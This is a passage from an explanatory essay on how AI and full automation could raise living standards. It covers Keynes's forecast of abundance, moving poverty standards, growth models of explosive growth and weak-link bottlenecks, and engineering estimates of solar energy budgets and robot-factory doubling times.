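Poor countries still have most of this gain ahead of them. UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026) finds that a child in the worst country is 57 times as likely to die before five as a child in the best. Child mortality fell by 3.9 percent a year between 2000 and 2015, but has fallen by only 1.5 percent a year since. On current trends, another 27.3 million young children will die before 2030. With money, clinics and peace, but no new inventions, every country could reach the average death rate of rich ones,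 and 17.4 million of those children would live.

### Keynes's forecast of abundance

Keynes made a prediction of abundance that is now old enough to check. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he argued that the Depression was hiding a much longer upward trend. He thought that no period in the four thousand years before 1700 had been more than about twice as comfortable as another, but that the standard of life in Europe and the United States had since risen about fourfold. He predicted that in "progressive countries" it would be four to eight times higher again within a hundred years, and said that still more was possible.

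Keynes's forecast that income would rise four to eight times in a century implies growth of between 1.4 and 2.1 percent a year. It turned out to be about right, though it looked bold in 1930. On the Maddison figures, British income per person in 2016 was a little over four times its 1930 level, and American income a little over five times. The forecast held even though Keynes had assumed that there would be no important wars and no important rise in population, and both occurred.

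Keynes also expected people to care less about money. Once they had met their basic needs, they would turn to other things and work mainly because idleness made them restless. He thought "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week" would be enough work to prevent that restlessness.

Keynes's prediction has not come true, and the economist Kaushik Basu calls it far off the mark in Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren*. A full-time job in Britain or the United States took somewhat under 50 hours a week in 1930 and takes about 40 now. Averaged over the year, with holidays and part-time jobs included, an American worker works about 35 hours a week and a German about 26. People also start work later and spend longer in retirement. But the economists Valerie Ramey and Neville Francis, who counted housework and schooling as well as paid work, found that Americans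 gained only four or five hours of leisure a week over the twentieth century.

An American who worked 15 hours a week at today's average hourly output would have more than twice the average income of 1930. There are several competing explanations for why so few people live like this.

- **Unequal gains.** Robert Skidelsky, Keynes's biographer, points out in Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* that working hours stopped falling in the 1980s, and that the well-off have taken most of the gains in productivity since then. This must be part of the answer for people on low pay. It does not explain why the well-off themselves work so much. The economic historian Dora Costa found that the worst-paid American men worked the longest days in the 1890s, whereas by 1991 the best-paid did.
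- **Competition with other people.** Keynes distinguished needs that we feel whatever our neighbours have from needs to feel superior to them, and admitted that the second kind might never run out. He may simply have underrated how much spending goes on them.
- **New things to buy.** A person in 1930 could not want a foreign holiday by jet, a hip replacement or a computer. The old basket of goods became cheap, but people did not stay with the old basket.
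- **The price of time off.** When an hour of work pays five times as much, an hour of leisure costs five times as much in lost earnings. Higher income makes people want more leisure, while its higher cost pushes the other way.
- **The jobs on offer.** Few employers will hire someone for 15 hours a week on the same hourly pay, and many American workers would lose their health insurance.

These explanations are compatible, and nobody has convincingly separated their effects. Keynes predicted growth well by extending a growth rate, but he guessed badly about what people would want once they were richer. This is only one forecast, and he may have been lucky about growth, but it is a reason to trust predictions that AI will raise output more than predictions that it will bring a life of leisure. Full automation would also differ from past growth, because people might stop working when nobody needed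 to hire them.

### What has not become cheap

Bresnahan and Gordon describe an old puzzle about whether people would rather spend $1,000 on goods from the 1893 Sears mail-order catalogue, at 1893 prices, or from the 1993 edition. Most people want some of each. They would buy work trousers at $2.29 from the 1893 catalogue, and steak at 50 cents a pound if they could, then spend the rest on video recorders and other things that nobody could buy in 1893. Prices rose more than tenfold over the century according to official indexes, but Bresnahan and Gordon think most people would judge the rise to be between three- and sevenfold.

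Pay rose far more than tenfold, though, so even the steak took fewer hours of work to buy. The goods and services that stayed expensive by that measure consist mostly of human time or scarce land. A haircut takes a barber about as long as it did in 1900. Nurses cannot double the number of patients they wash and dress every few decades, so the price of nursing rises with their pay (economists call this Baumol's cost disease). Some services have become harder to afford. A middle-class family in London in 1900 usually had a live-in servant, and much richer families now do without one.

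Housing has followed a similar path because land has become more expensive. Katharina Knoll, Moritz Schularick and Thomas Steger traced house prices in 14 rich countries from 1870 to 2012. Adjusted for inflation, prices were roughly flat until the mid-twentieth century and then rose steeply. Higher land prices accounted for about 80 percent of the increase since the Second World War, and building costs for most of the rest.

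Full automation could make care cheap for anyone willing to accept it from a machine. It could also make building cheap, but it could not put more homes within walking distance of central Paris. If everyone became fifty times richer and bid for the same streets, prices there would rise until most people still could not afford them. Better transport and new cities would help, as cars and suburbs once did. But people fifty times richer than us might still not pity us for where we live, and some might envy us.

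### How the standard of deprivation moves

Whether life today will look deprived depends on the standard that later people use, and such standards rise with income. The World Bank's three poverty lines, last revised in 2025, are $3.00 a day for the poorest countries, $4.20 for lower-middle-income countries and $8.30 for upper-middle-income countries, in 2021 prices. The Bank derives them from the lines that governments in each group set. The typical line in rich countries is roughly ten times the lowest of the three. These figures already allow for price differences between countries, so the gap reflects different ideas of what counts as poverty.

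Martin Ravallion, Shaohua Chen and Prem Sangraula compared national poverty lines in 2009. The lines hardly varied among the poorest countries, presumably because they covered little more than food. Among the others, the lines rose by about a dollar for every three dollars of extra average consumption.

The same thing happens within a country over time. Gordon Fisher, who studied the history of American poverty lines, found that the minimum budgets drawn up by experts between 1905 and 1960 rose by about 0.75 percent for every 1 percent rise in average income. The official American line is an exception, because the government has adjusted it only for inflation since the 1960s.

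An ordinary American home in 1900 would count as deprived by today's standards, though the family living in it would have thought of itself as normal. The economic historian Stanley Lebergott estimated that about 3 percent of homes had electric light that year and about 15 percent had a flush toilet. The typical family lit its home with lamps, used an outdoor privy and carried in water by the bucket. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, now counts a home as deprived if it is too dark, or if it has neither an indoor toilet nor a bath or shower.

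If Fisher's relationship held through a fifty-fold rise in income, the poverty line would rise about 19-fold. For an American family of four, it would go from about $32,000 a year to about $600,000 in today's money, and nearly everyone now alive would fall below it.

Life today could count as deprived after far less than a fifty-fold gain. Many researchers set the poverty line at about half of a country's median income. By that rule, today's typical person would count as poor once the median had doubled, which takes 35 years at 2 percent growth. The claim that the present will one day look deprived is therefore probably true, but ordinary growth is enough to make it true, so it gives little support to the idea that AI will bring anything extraordinary.

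There are good reasons for the standard to move. Adam Smith observed in 1776 that an English day labourer would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, although the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. Some needs also appear because society reorganises around an invention. In Bresnahan and Gordon's example, someone in a modern suburb is badly off without a car, but their grandparents could walk to the shops and greeted neighbours on the way. Judging the grandparents' lives by how we would feel without a car exaggerates what they lacked. A family brought here from 1895 would marvel at a great deal but might also miss parts of their old life, such as the dance hall.

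A moving standard does not prove that people today are badly off. If it did, every generation would become deprived as soon as a richer one came along, even if nothing in its own life had changed. Some conditions are bad for people whatever anyone else has. Parents in 1750 grieved when their children died, even though such deaths were normal, and those deaths were a misfortune before there were vaccines to prevent them. Later generations could fairly pity us for dementia, chronic pain and dangerous work, because we already suffer from them. It is less clear that they should pity us for lacking pleasures nobody has yet thought of. People who lived before string quartets did not miss them, though their lives might have been better with them.

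## Growth theory on what full automation would do to output

Nobody has observed an economy without human workers, so economists study the possibility with mathematical models of how people, machines and ideas together produce output. Nearly all the standard models imply much faster growth if machines can do everything. Economists disagree about how fast output would grow while machines can do almost everything, and about how long that stage would last.

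### Reinvesting output in machine workers

A production function is a formula for how much an economy can produce from its inputs. A common textbook version is

*Y* = *A* × *K*<sup>1/3</sup> × *L*<sup>2/3</sup>

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital (machines, buildings and software), *L* is the number of workers and *A* is productivity, which rises as people find better methods. If a country doubles its capital but has no more workers, output rises by only 26 percent, because 2<sup>1/3</sup> is about 1.26. Each further machine has fewer people to run it. Eventually a country that saves a constant share of its income spends all of those savings on replacing worn-out equipment, and growth stops unless *A* keeps rising.

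If machines can do every job, the country can build workers in the same way as it builds factories. It can double *K* and *L* together, which doubles output, and the formula reduces to

*Y* = *B* × *K*

where *B* is the yearly output from each dollar of capital, machine workers included. If people save a share *s* of output and a share *d* of the capital wears out each year, the economy grows at a rate of *sB* − *d*. Capital in rich countries is worth roughly two and a half years of output, so *B* is about 0.4. Suppose that *B* stays there, that people save a fifth of output, and that 5 percent of capital wears out each year. Growth is then 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3 percent a year.

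Rich countries have grown at 3 percent before, but this growth would continue without more people or new ideas. New ideas would speed it up. If better designs raise *B* by 4 percent a year, *B* doubles about every 18 years, and growth rises from 3 percent to 11 percent after 18 years and 27 percent after 36. Cheaper robots or higher saving would bring faster growth sooner, but how fast robots could actually multiply is an engineering question.

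Trammell and Korinek reviewed models of this kind and found the basic result, that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, to be robust. Automating research as well would bring the increase sooner, but automating research alone might not cause it.

### Ideas that become harder to find

A thousand factories can all use the same better method, though each needs its own machines. So if an economy doubles its machines and workers and also finds better methods, its output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

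In a 2021 report, Tom Davidson, then Roodman's colleague at Open Philanthropy, added AI systems to the feedback loop between people and ideas behind Roodman's curve. As *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) summarises his argument, more ideas lead to more AI systems, which lead to more ideas.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, showed that models in which research drives growth generally produce explosive growth once a society can add to its workforce by reinvesting output, so the result does not depend on one particular model. They considered this fairly strong evidence because the same models also account reasonably well for the long Malthusian stagnation and the steady growth since. But several rival theories also fit steady growth, and Erdil and Besiroglu thought high confidence in explosive growth was unwarranted.

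The main force working against an explosion in growth is that ideas become harder to find, as Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two co-authors documented in 2020. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled roughly every two years since the early 1970s, but by the 2010s each doubling took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort had risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s, but productivity grew no faster.

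Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the equation that economists use for this. In a slightly rearranged form, it is

growth rate of *A* = δ × *R*<sup>λ</sup> / *A*<sup>β</sup>

*R* is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working on the same problems at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. The estimates for the whole American economy imply a β of about 3 if λ is 1, so after productivity doubles, it takes eight (2<sup>3</sup>) times as many researchers to keep it growing at the same rate.

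Growth fades away if the number of researchers stays fixed. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones concludes that long-run growth depends on growth in the number of people looking for ideas. Rich countries have kept that number rising by educating more people and sending more of them into research. Neither can go on forever, and birth rates are falling. On this theory, growth would probably slow gradually without AI, so AI researchers would have to make up for the shortfall in human researchers before they could raise growth above 2 percent.

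Automating too much research might also slow the growth of knowledge. In a simulation in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), AI makes it easier to combine existing ideas but also leads researchers to combine ideas that are closer together. Knowledge grows faster at first as AI takes over research tasks, but past a certain level of automation it grows more slowly. The result comes from assumed functional forms, so it shows one way automated research could disappoint but gives little evidence of how likely that is.

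### When automated AI research makes growth explode

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, and so start an "intelligence explosion". Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones brought the idea into growth theory in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In their model, a machine's capability grows at a rate that depends on how capable it already is. Progress fades if each improvement is harder to make than the last, but capability becomes infinite in a finite time if returns increase. They concluded that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas, but that a few tasks resistant to automation might prevent this.

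Recent models are more specific about the loop. Suppose that AI can do research as well as a person. The number of AI researchers is then the available computing power *C* multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so *A* now stands for how much work a given set of chips can do. Putting *R* = *C* × *A* into the equation above gives

growth rate of *A* = δ × *C*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>

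Improving software now speeds up further progress by adding researchers, but also slows it by using up the easy ideas. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6, a tenfold gain in efficiency makes progress about 1.6 times as fast. If β is 1 instead, the same gain slows progress by more than a third. Software research can therefore keep accelerating on its own only if λ is larger than β.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes how researchers usually judge whether the loop would explode. They compare how fast algorithms have improved with how fast the effort spent improving them has grown. If the algorithms have improved faster, the loop should explode once AI supplies the effort. But a million AI researchers working side by side may achieve much less than this comparison suggests, because some steps have to wait for others.

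Ord points out that these models describe an explosion in the quantity of labour, and that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion in intelligence. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) tries to separate the two. Greater efficiency works like population growth among AI researchers, because the same chips can run more of them. If AI systems became more capable but no more efficient, their number would stay fixed, and a fixed population of researchers cannot sustain exponential growth when ideas are getting harder to find.

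*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends Davidson's earlier analysis from software to the whole economy by connecting research on software, research on chips and the production of everything else. Better technology in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more chips and more research.

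A simplified calculation shows how such loops add up. Suppose that 1 percent more output today leads, through extra machines and ideas, to another 0.5 percent later, then 0.25 percent, and so on. The total gain is 2 percent. If each round is instead 0.9 times the size of the one before, the total is 10 percent, and at 0.95 it is 20 percent. Once each round is larger than the last, the total has no limit and growth explodes. Small increases in automation therefore matter much more near this threshold than far below it.

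*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, estimates that automating 8 percent of tasks in every sector would double the long-run growth rate, and automating 13 percent would make growth explode. Automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods. Chip research takes 18 times as many people as it once did, but chips have improved more than a million-fold, a far larger gain for the added effort than other fields of research have achieved.

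In a further calculation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of tasks elsewhere, and output becomes infinite within six years. Davidson and colleagues do not treat this as a forecast. It ignores bottlenecks, and they add that an economy only just over the threshold might need many decades to explode. (One of them, Anton Korinek, now leads research on the economics of AI at Anthropic's in-house institute, though the work dates from Korinek's time at the University of Virginia.)

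Forethought, the research group where Davidson now works, has also put rough odds on the separate loops. Its *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50 percent chance that better software alone would keep AI progress accelerating once AI does the research, 65 percent for better chip technology alone, and 80 percent for making more chips. These are personal judgements, but the ordering makes sense, since making more chips requires the fewest new ideas.

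Ord's main objection to such models is that each trip round the loop takes time. If every generation of AI took six months to develop, and successive generations were two, three, four and then five times as capable as the one before, and so on, AI would be about 40 million times as capable after five years. But it would never become infinitely capable at any date unless the six months shrank towards zero. Training runs, experiments and chip factories all take time, so Ord thinks true singularities are harder to reach than the economic models suggest. This matters less for living standards, because a fifty-fold gain does not require anything to become infinite.

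### Why infinite output of some tasks leaves the total finite

The low threshold of 13 percent depends on the assumption that enough output from machines can always make up for a shortage of human work. The economists who expect slower growth reject this assumption.

Their favourite illustration is the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because rubber seals had stiffened in the cold. Better engines would not have saved it. Similarly, a company with brilliant designers sells nothing if it cannot deliver its products. Tasks like these are weak links, meaning essential tasks that improve slowly and so limit total output.

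Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build a growth model around them. With a list of tasks whose outputs are *Y*<sub>1</sub>, *Y*<sub>2</sub> and so on, total output is

*Y* = (*Y*<sub>1</sub><sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + *Y*<sub>2</sub><sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + …)<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

The number σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can replace another. When σ is exactly 1/2, the formula for two tasks simplifies to

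1/*Y* = 1/*Y*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*Y*<sub>2</sub>

If each task produces 10 units, total output is 5. If the first task's output rises to 100, the total rises to only 9.1. If the first task's output becomes infinite, its term in the formula is zero and the total is 10, the limit set by the second task. This limit exists for any σ below 1, because the exponent (σ−1)/σ is then negative, and an infinite number raised to a negative power is zero. At σ = 1 or above, infinite output of one task would make total output infinite.

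The gain from making some tasks infinitely productive depends on the share *s* of GDP that now goes to them:

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − *s*))<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup>

Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 1/2, infinitely productive software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2 percent. With σ at 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain is less than 1 percent. They estimate that work someone could do remotely with a computer makes up a third of GDP, and that making all of it infinitely productive would raise output by about 19 percent at the same σ.

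These numbers are so small partly because the formula leaves everyone else where they are. A country with infinite free software would have no use for its programmers at their old desks, and they could do something else. If all the freed workers and capital move to the remaining tasks, and are as good at them as the people already there, the exponent rises from σ/(1−σ) to 1/(1−σ). With σ at 0.3, that changes the results a great deal:

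| Share of today's GDP that machines make infinitely productive | Output if nothing else changes | Output if freed workers and capital move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 times today's | 1.03 times |
| One-third (computer-based work) | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 720 times |

The last column is far too optimistic, since many accountants would make poor electricians and no real machine is infinitely productive. But it shows that weak links don't rule out a fifty-fold gain, although they do rule out endless explosive growth for as long as people still do something essential. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that checking the machines' work will be the last such task, and that this would prevent a singularity even if AI carried out 99 percent of everything else. Even if that is right, people could still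 end up many times richer than they are now.

After such a gain, growth would slow to the rate at which people get better at the tasks left to them. The cause is Baumol's cost disease, which has made nursing expensive. As machines make most things cheap, people spend a growing share of their income on whatever still needs human time, and the economy's growth rate moves towards that of those services. Jones and Tonetti guess that people improve at a given task by about 0.5 percent a year without help from machines. A graduate today is probably not much better than one in 1950 at writing an essay or inverting a matrix by hand.

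Nobody can observe σ directly, so Jones and Tonetti start from studies of how easily firms replace workers with capital in general. Those studies mostly give values between 0.3 and 0.7, and σ should be lower, because firms can also respond by automating new tasks. Spending on computers also suggests that σ is low. Computing power has become millions of times cheaper, yet computers' share of private business income fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently. If computers could easily replace other inputs, firms would have bought so many more of them that the share would have risen.

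### What past automation contributed

Jones and Tonetti use the same model to work out how much of past growth came from automation. In the model, people or machines can do each task, and a firm uses whichever is cheaper. Suppose packing boxes by machine gets steadily cheaper. The firm switches when the machine costs as much as the packer, so it saves nothing at first. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving and the packer would hardly have improved.

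Productivity growth then has two parts. One is a baseline from improvements that affect every task, and the other is capital's share of income multiplied by how much faster machines improve than people. In American private business from 1950 to 2023, productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year after allowing for increases in labour and capital. The baseline was at most −0.1 percent a year. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, and that gap, multiplied by capital's 35 percent share of income, accounts for nearly all the growth.

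Jones and Tonetti then imagine that after 1950 firms could keep improving their machines but could not use them for new tasks. Productivity growth would have been at least 87 percent lower. Machines would have become much better at the third of tasks they already did, but the other two-thirds would have limited overall growth. Growth came from both improving machines and steadily using them for new tasks.

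Because no statistical office counts automated tasks, Jones and Tonetti based this result on estimates from ChatGPT. They asked it to list the tasks essential to each industry and to judge what fraction of each one machines did in different years. Its answers imply that machines did 33 percent of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. The estimated loss of growth from freezing automation is 87 percent with σ at 0.3 and 57 percent with σ at 0.1. With σ at 0.5 it is 134 percent, which means that productivity would have shrunk. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the advantage of machines over people nearly vanishes and the calculation breaks down. The 87 percent figure is best read as "most" of growth, since it varies this much with the assumptions and the January 2026 version of the paper had reported a loss of essentially all growth.

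By ChatGPT's estimate, machines took over about 70 percent of the tasks that American workers had been doing between 1950 and 2023, yet growth did not speed up. If that estimate is even roughly right, a model with a 13 percent threshold must be missing something, most likely bottlenecks.

### Two simulations of the future

In their simulations of the future, Jones and Tonetti assume the economy spends a fixed share of its output on research. New ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. Nobody knows whether machines will eventually do every task, so each simulation has three versions. In the first, people keep 3 percent of tasks forever. In the second, their share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the third, machines take over the last human task at some date.

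The cautious simulation assumes that AI continues the pattern of automation since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be if growth stayed constant. A fifty-fold gain would take well over a century. The three versions look the same for about 75 years, so whether the last human tasks are ever automated makes little difference to people alive today.

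The fast simulation assumes that machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, outpacing people by 9.5 percentage points a year instead of 3.6. Growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. The fifty-fold gain arrives in the 2050s, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. However, the simulation starts with growth of 4.2 percent a year, and American income per person has grown much more slowly than that so far this decade.

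The results have changed with each revision. In the January version, incomes on the cautious path were 19 percent above trend after forty years, compared with 13 percent now. In slides for a talk Jones gave in May, growth on the fast path reaches 13 percent by 2040, up from just under 10 percent in the March paper. The exact dates deserve little weight, but in every version growth accelerates gradually over decades.

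The slow build-up has a simple explanation in terms of the loops described earlier. Let Φ be the share of a gain in output that comes back in the next round. If population grows at a rate *n*, long-run growth of income per person is

*g* = Φ*n* / (1 − Φ)

In the cautious simulation, Φ is 0.95 and population grows by 1 percent a year, which gives long-run growth of 19 percent a year, but the economy takes generations to get near that rate. In the fast simulation, Φ is about 2, well above the threshold of 1, but the explosion still takes around 40 years.

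Φ depends mainly on how quickly machines take over the tasks that people still do. Machines take over about 1.7 percent of those tasks each year in the cautious simulation and about 4 percent in the fast one, at the start. People still did 19 percent of tasks in 2023. If the rates stayed constant, it would take about 170 years to get that down to 1 percent in the cautious case and about 75 years in the fast one. (The rates rise as the simulations go on, so the models get there sooner.)

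### How soon machines could do the last human tasks

Critics of this work mostly accept its logic but object to the speeds it predicts. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) observes that the building blocks of the model would have been familiar ten years ago and nothing in it is specific to AI. In the model, one stock of ideas improves all machines at once. In reality, whoever automates a bottleneck could make a fortune, so companies should direct their research at the tasks that hold everything else back.

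*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) provides some theoretical support. In its model, machines learn from data, and capital goes disproportionately to the tasks with the least data. Under a wide range of assumptions, including that weak links strongly limit output, machines eventually do every task. But the model shows only the eventual outcome, which could take ten years or three hundred. Hospitals and builders have had the incentive to save on labour that Coey describes for a century, yet nursing and wiring still take many hours of human work.

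Coey's other objections are about what AI changes. An AI system that writes software behaves much like a worker, and a company can buy more such workers, so a model should include a stock of digital labour that grows with investment. AI could also make research more productive by finding and combining earlier results, in which case past data on how hard ideas are to find would be a poor guide. And it might make people much better at the tasks they keep, for example by helping a nurse look after more patients, but the Jones–Tonetti model does not allow for this. Coey admits that suggesting these changes is far easier than building a model that includes them. Davidson and colleagues have built part of such a model, with separate stocks of software and chip technology. They agree that bottlenecks matter, but find that growth can still explode if machines take over new tasks fast enough.

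Bayesian Investor goes further and gives a date. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people will probably still be doing for several decades, such as comforting a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth needs. Earlier machines each did one job, but AI systems now apply what they learn from one task to others, and Bayesian Investor thinks this will soon work for robots too. The data behind the simulations end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show any such change.

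If that is right, the elasticity σ hardly matters, because it determines how much the remaining human tasks hold back output, and no important ones would remain. Jones and Tonetti would not dispute this, since growth in their model explodes once the last weak link is automated. **The two camps differ mainly over how fast machines will take over the tasks that still need people**, especially how soon robots will be able to do ordinary physical work. Past trends, if they continue, imply many decades, while Bayesian Investor's forecast implies about four years and will be easy to check.

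The same race between automation and the tasks left to humans occurs within AI research. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but, as Jones says, people still decide which matrix to invert. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* finds that if the share of research tasks only humans can do shrinks too slowly, those tasks take up a growing share of research costs and eventually set the pace of research, even if everything else improves rapidly.

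People may still do some tasks without limiting growth much. Building a power station doesn't require professional athletes, so an economy in which machines made chips, robots and electricity could expand quickly regardless of how many people played football. Official GDP might leave out much of this growth, as in Trammell and Jones's example of food and string quartets. People would have far more goods and perhaps far better medicine than anyone has today, but about as much human company and care.

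Even if machines did every task, the economy would still have other weak links. Bayesian Investor expects energy to be among the limits on growth after 2030, and Conversable Economist notes that AI cannot create more land or natural resources. Most of the growth models discussed here leave out such inputs, which is one reason the output they predict can reach infinity.

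## Engineering estimates of how much could be produced

Several researchers have tried to estimate how much AI and robots could make from the available energy and materials, and how soon, assuming these machines can do nearly all human work. They look at physical limits on growth, including how much sunlight machines could capture and how quickly factories could build more factories.

### An energy budget for each person

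Carl Shulman, who researches what an economy run by AI would be like, estimated how much solar energy people could use in an interview titled *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (Wiblin and Harris 2024). About 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. Capturing 5 to 10 percent of that would yield 1 to 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> watts, or 1.25 to 2.5 million watts for each of 8 billion people. People now use about 2,250 watts each, counting all fuels and electricity.

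A human brain runs on about 20 watts and a whole body on about 100. If machines became that efficient, a million watts per person could run either 50,000 artificial brains or 10,000 human-sized robots for everyone alive. Shulman values the brains' work at more than $50 billion a year per person. At $100 an hour around the clock, it would come to about $44 billion. These figures measure the amount of work, not income, because labour that plentiful would sell for a tiny fraction of today's wages.

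The energy arithmetic is right, but its assumptions are generous, because today's machines need much more power than brains and bodies do. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a four-part series by a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, assumes that a humanoid robot draws about 1,000 watts. It also assumes that a 12,000-watt server does as much computing as 30 brains, which is 400 watts per brain, though the estimate of the brain's computing power could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. At those rates, a million watts would run 1,000 robots or computing equal to that of 2,500 brains.

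Space for the panels is a tighter limit. Binder designs a solar panel that turns a quarter of the sunlight into electricity. In a sunny place, it delivers about 40 watts per square metre after losses, averaged over day and night. Collecting 5 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth would take about 250 million square kilometres of these panels, half of the planet's surface, and collecting 10 percent would take all of it. Covering all the land would yield only 750,000 watts per person.

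*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, says that people could raise world energy use a hundredfold by capturing the sunlight on less than 2 percent of the oceans. But the calculation assumes 500 watts per square metre, which would require panels that waste nothing and a sun that is always fairly high. If panels produced 40 watts per square metre instead, a hundredfold rise would take about an eighth of the oceans.

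Solar panels on just 5 percent of the world's land, an area about the size of Australia, would still provide 37,000 watts per person. That is over 16 times what people use now, and enough to run 37 of today's robots for each person.

### Three stages of industrial growth

How fast an economy could approach an energy ceiling is a separate question. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes how physical production might speed up once AI is better than people at mental work.

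Robots would be scarce at first, so AI would direct human workers. In factories and on building sites, AI could watch and advise people through their phones. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply a twofold gain from better individual work, a threefold gain from better-run firms and a twofold gain from office workers moving into manual jobs.

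That estimate is probably too high. Good firms are good partly because they employ good workers, so multiplying the two gains counts some of the improvement twice. Binder cites American data showing that a factory at the 90th percentile of its industry makes only about 50 percent more than the average factory from the same inputs. Only about a third of the productivity differences between factories come from things AI could plausibly fix, such as poor management. Doubling the number of manual workers would also require more tools and machines.

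Next, robots would take over the physical work, including making more robots. A network of mines, mills and factories would make all of its own parts, so no single robot would have to copy itself.

The machines might eventually become microscopic, because small things can copy themselves faster than large ones. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the shortest possible doubling time is days or weeks. These animals show that things with brains and limbs can multiply quickly, but they don't have to make steel or microchips to do so.

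### How fast robots could double

Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast robot factories could multiply with today's physical technology and unlimited AI to run them. They start with American manufacturing, which produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all of that value were new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Paying for robot labour would lengthen the doubling time, but running the factories day and night would shorten it by more. Better management by AI could then cut it by a factor of two to four, so they estimate a doubling time of a year or less.

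One way to check the estimate is to calculate how long a robot would take to earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours, twice as productively, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. But that price assumes the robot's maker spreads the cost of its factory over about ten years of production. If the number of robots doubled every year, most factories would be new, and each robot would have to cover far more of the cost of building them. Allowing for that brings the estimate back to about a year.

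Both methods are rough. The note's main text estimates a doubling time on the order of a year, but its appendix ends with "a few years". The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in about two years, though people elsewhere in the economy supplied most of what those industries needed.

Growth would speed up if robots became cheaper to make. In most industries, production has to double between one and five times before costs halve, but there is no trustworthy figure for robots. If robot costs halved after every three doublings, and the first three doublings took a year each, the next three would take six months each and the three after that would take three months each. If this pattern continued, production would reach any size within six years, but physical limits would stop it. The calculation also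 assumes that factories, power stations and all other equipment get cheaper as fast as robots do.

### Input-output estimates of a yearly doubling

Binder's method uses much more data. Governments publish input-output tables that record what each industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his prediction was accurate to within a couple of percent. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy described by such tables can grow.

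For example, suppose an economy has two industries, steel mills and machine factories, that both run on the same kind of machine. Building one of these machines takes 2 tonnes of steel. In a year, a machine in a mill makes 4 tonnes of steel, and a machine in a factory builds one new machine. With 300 machines, growth is fastest if 100 work in mills and 200 in factories. The mills then make 400 tonnes, exactly enough for the factories to build 200 machines. If a tenth of the old machines wear out, the economy ends the year with 470, a gain of 57 percent. With more machines in the factories, there would be too little steel, and with more in the mills, some of the steel would go unused.

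For a real economy, the condition is

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

where *x* lists the output of every industry. *Ax* is what the industries use up in production, *Dx* replaces worn-out equipment, and *gBx* is the new equipment they need to grow at a rate *g*. The solution gives both the highest possible *g* and the mix of industries that achieves it.

Binder solved this for 398 American industries, using 2017 production methods and replacing every worker with robots and computers. A humanoid robot costs $30,000 in the main case. Each row of the table adds a further cost or delay to the rows above it:

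| What the calculation includes | Years to double, factories keeping today's hours | Years to double, factories running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Cost of robots and computers | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Time to build and install equipment | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume about half of output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

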